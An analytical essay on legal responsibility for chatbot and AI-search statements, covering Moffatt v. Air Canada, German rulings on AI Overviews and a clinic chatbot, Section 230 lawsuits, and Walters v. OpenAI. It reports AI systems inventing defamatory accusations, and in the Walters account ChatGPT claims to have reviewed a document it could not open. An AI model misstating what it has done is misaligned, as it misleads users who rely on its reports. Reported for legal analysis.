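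A chatbot's apology could be worth more as proxy speech. A human spokesperson can apologize for a company, and the supplier, unlike its chatbot, can accept blame, refund the fee and correct the system. But if nobody at the supplier knows about the mistake, "we apologize for the incorrect information" is worth no more than the bank's recording. It may even do harm if the customer believes she has complained to the company and so doesn't write to anyone who could change her bill.

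### Where the proxy account works best and worst

The proxy account works best when a company presents a chatbot under its own name, invites particular people to ask about matters the company decides, and can check the answers against its own records. The town's speeding fines and the supplier's cancellation fee both fit. Here the company's general assurance covers each answer, because a customer who asks what she will have to pay wants the right figure for her own contract, not one that is usually right.

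The idea that a company speaks through its machine is weakest for a general chatbot on subjects where the provider has no policy and no special knowledge, and weaker still when the user has supplied the claim or asked for fiction. A provider that offers such a chatbot as a source of information vouches that its answers are reliable enough to be worth consulting, but perhaps for nothing more. One wrong date for a battle doesn't make that claim false, any more than one wet day refutes a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. On this reading, a user who relied on the date has a complaint about the error only if the chatbot is less reliable than the provider led her to expect.

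## How courts decide whose statement it is

Courts decide who is legally responsible for a chatbot's statement by applying the rule the plaintiff sued under, such as a rule about careless advice, misleading advertising or damage to a reputation. They don't need a theory of assertion to do this. In most of these cases, they have also had to address some version of the argument that nobody at the company chose the words.

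### Chatbots on company websites

The best-known case closely resembles that of the electricity supplier's customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying his ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

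In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

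The airline's argument was weak even if the chatbot did resemble an employee, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers. But the decision is narrower than its reputation, because Rivers found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a more careful airline might have won. Rivers awarded Moffatt roughly what he would have had if Air Canada had honored the chatbot's answer, but he did so because the airline had been careless, not because the answer was binding.

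A German case comes closer to treating a chatbot's answer as the company's own. OLG Hamm, a higher regional court in western Germany, ruled in a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training. A consumer association sued the company for misleading advertising.

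Aesthetify admitted that the answers were false but denied that they were its acts. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any single answer. Nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake. An outside firm had built the chatbot and given it only Aesthetify's own texts, which never called the two directors specialists. Löhr describes much the same responsibility gap, which Aesthetify used as a legal defense.

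The judges answered that the company had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could set its limits. As proof, they noted that Aesthetify switched the chatbot off after the association complained, then had it changed. It is now instructed to answer neutrally when a question contains the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter removes that word from its replies. The judges also relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, about a website that assembled contracts from customers' answers. That court had treated the software's contracts as the operator's own business conduct, although no person worked on any of them.

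The comparison with the contract generator is imperfect, as the judges recognized, because people had written the generator's clauses in advance, while Aesthetify's chatbot may have composed its own sentences. The judges thought this made no difference because both programs handled each request without human help. But the generator's operator had at least approved every clause, and nobody at Aesthetify had approved the claim about specialist titles. The changes to the chatbot also prove less than the court suggests. They show that the company could prevent this mistake once it knew of it, but a company can also prevent many mistakes that other people make once it knows of them. The court's better argument is that the chatbot was a technical means by which the company communicated with potential patients. Aesthetify had invited people to ask about its services, and it knew its doctors' qualifications.

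The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules for companies whose services other people misuse. People considering cosmetic treatment were obviously going to ask about specialist titles, and Aesthetify advertised other doctors' titles, so it should have checked those answers before launching the chatbot. Aesthetify was also responsible for the firm that built the chatbot, so a deployer can't escape an order of this kind by blaming a contractor. The judges did not decide what should happen if a leading question provokes the false answer, because the questions in this case were neutral.

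DLA Piper overstates the Canadian and German decisions when it sees in them a possible trend towards courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. In the Canadian case, Moffatt had to show carelessness. In the German case, the Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the association's costs, but it didn't award anything to a patient. An order like the Hamm court's would stop the electricity supplier's chatbot from telling later customers that cancelling is free, but it wouldn't remove the fee from this customer's bill.

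According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law known as AB 316 applies when someone sues a company over harm from an AI system that the company developed, modified or used. The company may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it may still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much others were to blame. The law does not make the system's statements the company's own.

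### Google and the invented scam

Unlike a customer who complains about a chatbot's answer, people whom a system describes to strangers have had no conversation with the company, and they may learn of a false statement only when their business declines. LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court I, concerns two related publishing companies in this position.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to businesses they had no connection with, listed the typical signs of the scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which didn't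 mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. On February 10 a search still produced a similar overview. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

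The judgment is dated May 28, 2026, and Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, gives the same date. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, published on June 12, instead reports that the court ruled "on Friday". Google announced that it would appeal, and no outcome had become public by early December.

German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an infringement and someone who only contributes to it. The direct infringer has to stop, whether or not it was at fault. A search engine that lists other people's pages normally counts as a contributor and has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Google asked to be treated the same way, arguing that it hadn't adopted the overview's content as its own because users could see from the links that it was based on other people's pages.

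The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure, including the opening "Yes", the headings and the advice, and because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Its main reason was that the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the other businesses, so Google couldn't be passing on someone else's statement.

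This last reason seems the strongest, because it rules out the only other candidates. In the Kannada case, Google shared the responsibility with the author of the page it had quoted, but here there was nobody to share it with. The "Yes" also matters because, as in the conversation about the umbrella, it turned a suspicion in the question into a claim in the answer.

The judges also considered what would follow if Google were right. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false overview that took some research to disprove. This is a reason to make Google answerable, but it wouldn't by itself show that the text was Google's statement. It is still a good argument for the remedy, particularly since Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without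 contacting their authors. The judges added that holding Google responsible for overviews wouldn't endanger search, because people can search the web without them.

The main publisher had objected to ten claims, and the court prohibited eight. It didn't prohibit the claim about working with a debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publisher hadn't shown it to be false. Nor did it prohibit the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means and used debt collection. In the judges' view, this was at most a conclusion readers might draw, and speakers aren't responsible for every conclusion readers draw from their words.

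That principle resembles Bender's distinction between what a speaker is on record as having said and what people infer from it. Its application here is puzzling, because the overview reproduced in the judgment ends with a warning about a well-known scheme that sells subscriptions dubiously and collects debts, and on an ordinary reading that claim was in the text.

### Search suggestions, Grok and a contrary ruling in Berlin

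The Federal Court of Justice had faced a simpler version of the problem in 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". The court held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions and not merely a passive carrier, because its own program turned users' searches into combinations of words. But Google had a duty to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

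So a text can be a company's own without the company being responsible for it from the start. The Munich judges distinguished the 2013 case on the ground that a suggestion helps form a question, while an overview gives an answer. This distinction is sensible because someone who sees a name next to "fraud" may suspect there is a story to read, but nobody has yet told her that the man is a fraudster.

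The two rulings are closer in practice than they look. The Munich judges left open the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. But they insisted that Google must then check every complaint, not just those about obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty may eventually matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

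In September 2025, a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok's X account responsible for a statement Grok had posted there (LG Hamburg, 2025). As heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes, Grok had written that Campact, a German campaign organization, was financed by taxpayers' money. The judges reasoned that the operator had at least adopted the statement by presenting it on the account. They also observed that Grok described its statements as based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight.

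Adoption doesn't depend on who wrote the words, so the politician who reads out a chatbot's speech adopts it. The Hamburg approach therefore avoids the hard question of authorship, and it suits a company that publishes a chatbot's posts under an account it runs. It would apply less clearly to a reply that only one user sees.

LG Berlin II (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had complained under trade mark and unfair competition law about AI-generated search answers about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker, the court refused to treat these answers as the search company's own commercial communication. It reasoned that users understood them as summaries of other people's websites and that the company only provided the technical framework. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a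 new search format* reports that the court regarded them as a "new search result format".

Some of the conflict comes from the different laws involved. One can think that Google accused a publisher of fraud without thinking that it advertised imitation perfume. The Munich court also put most weight on claims that no source contained, which a faithful summary wouldn't include. But the two courts do disagree about how an ordinary user reads an overview. The Munich judges thought that users see a complete statement and have little reason to check it against the links.

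That disagreement is partly factual, and the judges in Munich and Hamm settled it without any survey of users. The Hamm judges said they could tell how consumers would understand the chatbot because they were consumers themselves. Judges often reason this way about advertisements, which everyone has seen for decades. Generated answers are much newer, and people's habits with them may be changing quickly, so studies of what users take an overview to be would be more useful here than a judge's impression.

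Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and argues that an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content supports it, since the code doesn't treat providers as having written everything their models produce. This support is weak because a code about transparency and risk management doesn't need to settle who is responsible for a false accusation.

### Section 230 and the American lawsuits

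In the United States, whose statement it is matters especially because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this 1996 law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network, even if the network knew about the post.

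Section 230 protects a service only for content that others provide. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as its content provider, so a service that helps to create a text can lose protection for it. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Roommates.com, a website for finding a flatmate. The court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site made subscribers state their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from its own list of answers, and the court held that Section 230 didn't protect it for that part, but did protect it for whatever subscribers wrote in an open comments box.

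On this test, the protection for generated text should depend on where the offending part came from:

- If an overview invents a link between a publisher and a scam, as in Munich, the whole of the offending part comes from the provider's system. The case for protection is very weak.
- If it accurately summarizes a newspaper article that is itself false, the accusation comes from the newspaper. The system has only rephrased it, and a court could reasonably decide either way.
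- If a user dictates the accusation, as in the letter about the landlord, the user has supplied what makes the text unlawful.

Providers can argue that a model only rearranges text that other people provided, much as a search engine ranks pages. But a journalist also gets her vocabulary and most of her facts from other people, and her articles are still considered her own. In 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that generates text goes beyond selecting or arranging what others have written, and so would fall outside Section 230's protection. His remark has no legal force, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

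On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss a defamation suit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had filed in Delaware over statements by Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. It is the most recent significant ruling in an American defamation case over a chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck alleges that Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him.

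This victory is limited because, on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Adams wrote that the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the new questions for later. She didn't find that Bard's statements were Google's, or that Google has to pay anything.

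One of Starbuck's theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. If it did, attribution would be much easier, because Bard would be little more than a tool for carrying out Google's wishes and nobody could call its accusations unintended. But Starbuck says he got this information from the chatbot. Adams thought it too early to rule out that Google's AI can examine its own programming, and let the theory stand until the parties have exchanged evidence. The chatbot's explanation is still poor evidence, far weaker than internal documents would be, because it came from the same source as the accusations that Starbuck says are false.

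Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and later dropped that case. In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company says AI Overviews wrongly reported that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after searching for its name. As in the Munich case, the complaint is that Google's system attributed other firms' troubles to the plaintiff. If the customers confirm why they cancelled, the harm will be easier to show than in Starbuck's case.

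OpenAI won another case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025, partly because of its warnings to users, which the next section discusses. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision comparable to the Canadian and German ones on chatbots that misinform a company's own customers.

Delaware may also revive the idea that Air Canada's lawyers were mocked for. Claims Journal reports that less than two weeks before the Starbuck ruling, state officials presented a plan for a new kind of company, called an AIC, that would give legal personality to businesses that run autonomously. Such a company could presumably own and lose money, which would remove one reason for thinking that a machine can't bear a commitment. An AIC wouldn't help the electricity supplier much, since hiring one to answer customers would leave the supplier in the same position as hiring a call center does today.

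### Claiming the output as speech and disowning its content

Companies that deny having said what their systems write may also want the Constitution to protect that text as speech, but the two positions are hard to reconcile. In an American court, a provider that calls an answer its own speech weakens its claim that the information came from someone else, and its defense under Section 230 depends on that claim.

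In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died imitating a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 didn't cover them. The judges relied on the Supreme Court's recent suggestion that a platform's selection of videos is its own expressive activity. The argument applies even more readily to generated text, because the company's system also composes the words.

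Treating the output as speech wouldn't free a provider from liability. A newspaper's articles are plainly its speech, and it can still lose a libel suit, within limits set by the First Amendment. A provider could consistently take the same position and accept both the protection and the responsibility. It could also argue that its general choices about how a model should behave are expressive, even though it didn't choose a particular sentence. That distinction is fair, but it helps the provider less than it seems to if the company has also assured people that they can rely on the output.

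A company can seek protection for speech without claiming to be the speaker. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company relied on its users' right to receive speech, whatever its source. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed the company to raise its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. People have an interest in reading answers that a government might want to suppress, even if no one is speaking. But a right to receive an answer doesn't show that nobody should correct it when it is false.

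The Munich court classified the claim in Google's AI overview that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. It accepted that Google, although a foreign company, could in principle rely on freedom of expression. But it gave this freedom little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it was not any person's conviction. The court saw offering AI search as mainly a business activity and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate.

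Google might fairly complain that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement in deciding liability, but hardly did so in deciding whether freedom of opinion protected it. The idea of public commitment offers a defense of the court, because a company can be committed to a statement without believing it. If freedom of opinion exists largely to protect people's convictions, such a statement has a weaker claim to that protection.

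Still, the court's reasoning could apply too broadly. Newspapers are businesses too, and a press release may not express any individual's conviction. The court also didn't weigh users' interest in receiving information. It probably didn't need the argument about algorithms, because its second argument would apply equally to a human author. The disputed opinion was based on an invented connection with other businesses, and German courts give less protection to opinions based on false facts.

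### Whether the operator or the user produced the lyrics

A different chamber of the Munich court had already decided, on November 11, 2025, who is responsible for text that a model has memorised. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued, among other things, that the user should be responsible for a chatbot's output, since it exists only because the user asks for it.

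The court held that the lyrics stored in the model's parameters were copies, and that OpenAI was also responsible for the lyrics in the output. It reasoned that whoever controls an infringement commits it, and that OpenAI had that control. In its view, a user could take over that control by provoking a particular output, but simple requests for the lyrics didn't do so. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble a training corpus but not the training itself.

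*GEMA v. OpenAI* concerns copying. Someone who prints a love song doesn't thereby assert that he is in love, and copyright infringement doesn't depend on whether he does. The decision therefore supports the view that a provider is responsible for producing the output, but it can't establish that the provider is committed to what the output states.

Its treatment of users is useful in more cases. Someone who asks for a song by its title leaves all the words to the system, while someone who pastes in the first verse and tries dozens of prompts until the second appears has contributed much more. The same difference matters for false statements, although the Hamm court left that question open. A chatbot that calls a man a criminal in reply to a neutral question about him has supplied the accusation, but a user who demands ten reasons why he is a criminal has supplied most of it.

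### What the decisions bind

Few of these rulings are final, and only the one on autocomplete comes from a highest court. The table gives their status as far as it was public by early December 2026.

| Decision | Result | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, Federal Court of Justice, 2013 | Google responsible for its suggestions once it knows of a violation | Final |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | Airline pays for its chatbot's careless answer | Binds only the parties |
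| LG Hamburg, 2025 | Operator adopted Grok's post | Preliminary injunction |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Operator, not user, responsible for lyrics | Under appeal |
| OLG Hamm, May 2026 | Chatbot's answers are the company's own conduct | Not final in June; further appeal allowed |
| LG München I, May 2026 | Overview is Google's own statement | Interim injunction; Google announced an appeal |
| LG Berlin II, June 2026 | Search answers aren't the company's own commercial communication | Interim proceedings |
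| *Starbuck v. Google*, July 2026 | Case may continue | No finding on liability |

An interim ruling rests on less evidence than a full trial would. In Munich, the publishers established mainly through a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other businesses, and Google didn't seriously contest it. At a later trial, the court could hear witnesses and find different facts, though the legal reasoning about whose statement the generated text was wouldn't necessarily change.

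German regional courts don't bind one another, so the next judge to consider an AI Overview may follow the Munich court, the Berlin court or neither. A decision of the Federal Court of Justice would carry much more weight, since lower courts usually follow it. The case about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick has the clearest route to that court, because the Higher Regional Court in Hamm heard it at first instance and allowed a direct appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June.

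The electricity supplier's customer could cite *Moffatt* in any court, and a judge might well find it persuasive. But no judge would have to follow it, even in British Columbia, because a small claims tribunal decided it.

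## Whether a warning cancels the commitment

Suppose the electricity supplier had printed "AI can make mistakes" under its chat window. When the customer complained about the cancellation fee, the supplier could point to the notice and say it never promised her a correct answer. ChatGPT, Bard and Google's AI Overviews have all carried similar notices, and OpenAI and Google have both relied on them in court. The strength of this defense depends on how the notice affects the specific false statement.

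### Taking a claim back, hedging it and warning about it

An employee who tells the customer "Sorry, I was wrong, there is a fee" withdraws her claim and no longer has to defend it. If she instead hedges by saying "I think it's free, but I'm not certain," she is committed only to having some reason to think so, and the customer knows to ask someone else before acting on it.

Now suppose the employee says "Cancelling is free" while standing under a sign that reads "Our staff sometimes make mistakes". She has neither withdrawn nor hedged her claim, and the customer can still ask her how she knows. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) gives a similar example. A friend confidently gives Boyd directions to a new restaurant and adds that he is only human. The directions are wrong, and the friend says that Boyd should have double-checked. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology.

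A hedge helps the listener more than a standing notice does because it singles out the doubtful claims. The chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month gets 1,000 of them wrong. If every answer carries the same notice, a customer can learn from it only that hers has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead marked 3,000 answers as uncertain, and those included 800 of the 1,000 mistakes, a marked answer would have a 27% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one about 0.2%. Customers would then know which answers to check.

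A general notice still has some effect. It gives people a reason to check before they do anything costly, and a customer who ignores it may deserve part of the blame for her loss. In Marsili's terms, it can reduce the speaker's accountability for a mistake, but the speaker still has a duty to defend the claim or take it back. Such a notice suits a general chatbot better than the supplier's, because a user can look up the date of a medieval battle elsewhere, while the customer can check the cancellation fee only with the supplier, which has just told her the fee.

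### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

The leading American decision on such warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided on May 19, 2025. Mark Walters hosts two national radio shows about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a friend of his for more than a decade, edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint, and he asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint.

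OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. It is one party's account, but it cites the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

1. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately.
2. In a new chat, he gave ChatGPT the complaint's web address. It replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents.
3. He entered the address again. ChatGPT apologized, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement.
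4. He asked whether it could read the document. It answered yes and named Walters as the defendant.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

No such lawsuit existed, and Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. Riehl knew this and immediately suspected a mistake. He looked online for accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation then told him by phone that the story was "completely made up". When Riehl asked ChatGPT to explain the mismatch, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. Riehl never published the accusation.

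Throughout the exchange, a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning and advised users to evaluate the accuracy of the output.

### Why OpenAI won

Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarizes.

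The most relevant ground here was the meaning of the output. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood the output that way. She relied on OpenAI's warnings, but also on ChatGPT's replies that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. Riehl also had the real complaint, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and didn't believe the accusation.

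Walters also failed to show fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he didn't rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that no prudent person would release a program that makes up falsehoods about people. Cason answered that his argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the statement was false.

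Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the output hadn't harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits. The decision doesn't go that far. ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link was a much better warning than the line below the text box, because it was about this specific document. But ChatGPT then wrote that it had reviewed the document, and a user without a copy might have thought the problem was solved.

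The reasoning about "actual facts" also fails to distinguish understanding a claim from believing it. In a passage Goldman quotes, Cason wrote that a user like Riehl wouldn't have believed the output was stating facts "without attempting to verify it". But people verify a statement because they understand it as a claim that could be true. Riehl's search for accusations against Walters makes sense only if he had understood the output that way. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its memorandum that he briefly suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that weren't public. His disbelief is a good reason to think the output did Walters no harm, but a weaker reason to think it made no claim about him.

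### People who never accepted the warning

Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that disclaimers don't protect AI companies from libel suits. He points out that even if users give up their own right to sue by accepting a disclaimer, they can't give up the rights of the people the output defames. Walters, for example, didn't agree to anything when Riehl signed up for ChatGPT.

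Volokh also argues that an accusation is still an accusation when it comes with a warning of possible error. A newspaper that calls a man a child molester can't escape a libel suit by printing on its front page that it may sometimes publish inaccurate information. An accuser who begins "I may be misremembering" can be liable, and so can someone who repeats a libel while saying he doesn't believe it. Walters made the same point in his brief. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his comparison of OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …".

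These examples show that defamation law is stricter about hedges than ordinary conversation is. The gossip has made only a weak claim, and a listener who acts on it is partly to blame. But the neighbor whose reputation suffers had no chance to discount the rumor, so it is fair to hold the gossip responsible to him even if she owes her listener very little.

Volokh accepts that labeling a text as fiction may well work, because fiction doesn't claim to be true. He notes that AI companies don't use this label, which would be bad for business, and instead promote their products as generally reliable.

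Not all American precedents favor Volokh. OpenAI's memorandum cites several decisions in which cautionary words made a statement non-defamatory. In one of them, the words were hedges within the statement itself, such as "we believe", unlike a notice under a text box. But a New York appeals court reached the same result for a statement with a disclaimer about the accuracy of its information, which is much closer to OpenAI's notice.

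OpenAI also suggested, more broadly, that its outputs can never count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. If so, ChatGPT's accurate summary of the text Riehl pasted in wouldn't have stated any facts about the lawsuit either, and he would have had little reason to ask for it. In an earlier filing, OpenAI argued that Riehl's use of ChatGPT involved no "publication" because its terms describe ChatGPT as a tool that assists users. OpenAI won on grounds that don't depend on either argument.

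Volokh's point about waiver doesn't help the supplier's customer, because she could see the notice herself. She has to argue that, despite the notice, "Cancelling is free" was a definite answer to her question and the supplier invited her to rely on it.

### Why Munich and Georgia reached different results

Boyd reports that Google defended itself in the Munich case with the notice "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", and that the defense failed. According to the judgment of LG München I, however, Google argued at the hearing that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check an overview against its links. The judges didn't discuss any displayed warning and found that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they didn't decide whether a prominent notice would have protected Google.

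The judges did reject the idea behind such a notice, holding that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could find the error through further research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German courts hold a publisher to a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check every link.

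The two cases differed in both facts and law.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Publishers v. Google, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see the text | One journalist who had the real complaint | Anyone who made the search |
| Complaint to the company before the lawsuit | None | By email and through Google's form |
| What the plaintiff wanted | Money | An order to stop |
| Fault | Walters had to prove it | Not required |
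| Truth of the damaging factual claims | Plainly false | Google had to show they were true |

If Walters had asked a German court for an order to stop, he wouldn't have needed to prove fault. If the publishers had sued in Georgia, they would have had to show that Google was careless, but their argument about how readers would understand the text would have been much stronger than Walters's, because people searching for an unfamiliar shop don't know what Riehl knew. Walters lost on fault and the publishers didn't because the law differed, but much of the remaining difference between the cases comes from their facts.

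Cason also considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, whereas German courts consider how an unprejudiced and sensible audience would understand the text, including any context that audience could see. A clear warning inside an overview could count as part of that context, so a future German case might turn out differently. But the two courts do disagree about checking. Cason treated the need to verify ChatGPT's output as a sign that it stated no facts, while the Munich judges thought a statement someone could check was still a statement. The Munich view is more convincing because it also explains why people check.

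An English court could reject a claim like Walters's without deciding what effect the warning had. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that a plaintiff in England must show serious harm to his reputation. That is hard to do when the only person who read the statement didn't believe it.

### Whether readers notice and act on warnings

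Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, arguing that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on its chatbots' statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to decide this without evidence of how the warnings were worded, how prominent they were, and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Delaware, unlike Georgia, doesn't require a plaintiff to show that anyone believed the statement.

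The cases so far offer little evidence on these questions. Riehl did check, but he was a journalist who had used ChatGPT for months, and he had a copy of the complaint and the phone number of someone who could settle the matter. Starbuck alleges that one woman asked him whether an accusation was true, and that another person told him he believed a false report. If both had seen Google's warning, it would have led only one of them to check, but Starbuck doesn't mention any warning in his complaint.

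Tedone expects people to verify less as they come to trust AI more, even when there are disclaimers. This might happen because checking turns up fewer mistakes as systems improve. If 1% of answers are wrong, someone who checks every answer finds about one mistake in a hundred checks. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she finds about one in a thousand, and will probably stop checking long before she finds it. The disclaimer would still be true, but the checking it recommends would rarely seem worthwhile. Improving a system may therefore make users more likely to accept its remaining errors.

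### Who is supposed to do the checking

OpenAI's terms have put more of the work of checking output on users over time. The 2023 terms advised users to evaluate the accuracy of output "as appropriate for your use case". By June 2025, the terms read "You must evaluate Output for accuracy" and told users not to rely on it "as a sole source of truth", according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI.

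OpenAI's expert testified that a developer can't feasibly monitor the accuracy of each answer as the system generates it. That is a fair reason to ask users to help check answers, but many users can't check them either. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger's criminal record may have no legal complaint to compare with the answer and nobody to call to confirm it.

A company can work hard to make its model accurate and still honestly warn in its terms that mistakes remain, as the maker of a medical test does. But using the warning to deny that the output states facts at all conflicts with that effort. In *Walters*, OpenAI argued both that it had gone to great lengths to reduce false output and that no reasonable person could have taken the output at issue as factual. Both claims could be true of Riehl's strange exchange, but they are hard to reconcile as a general account of ChatGPT,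 because reducing factual errors matters only if people take the answers as factual.

A general warning also does little to guard users against a chatbot's false statements about what it has just done. ChatGPT told Riehl that it had reviewed a document it couldn't open. A user who had read the notice about "people, places, or facts" might doubt a detail in the summary, but would be less likely to suspect that ChatGPT hadn't read the document at all. If ChatGPT had kept to its earlier reply that it couldn't open the link, Riehl would have had no false summary to check.

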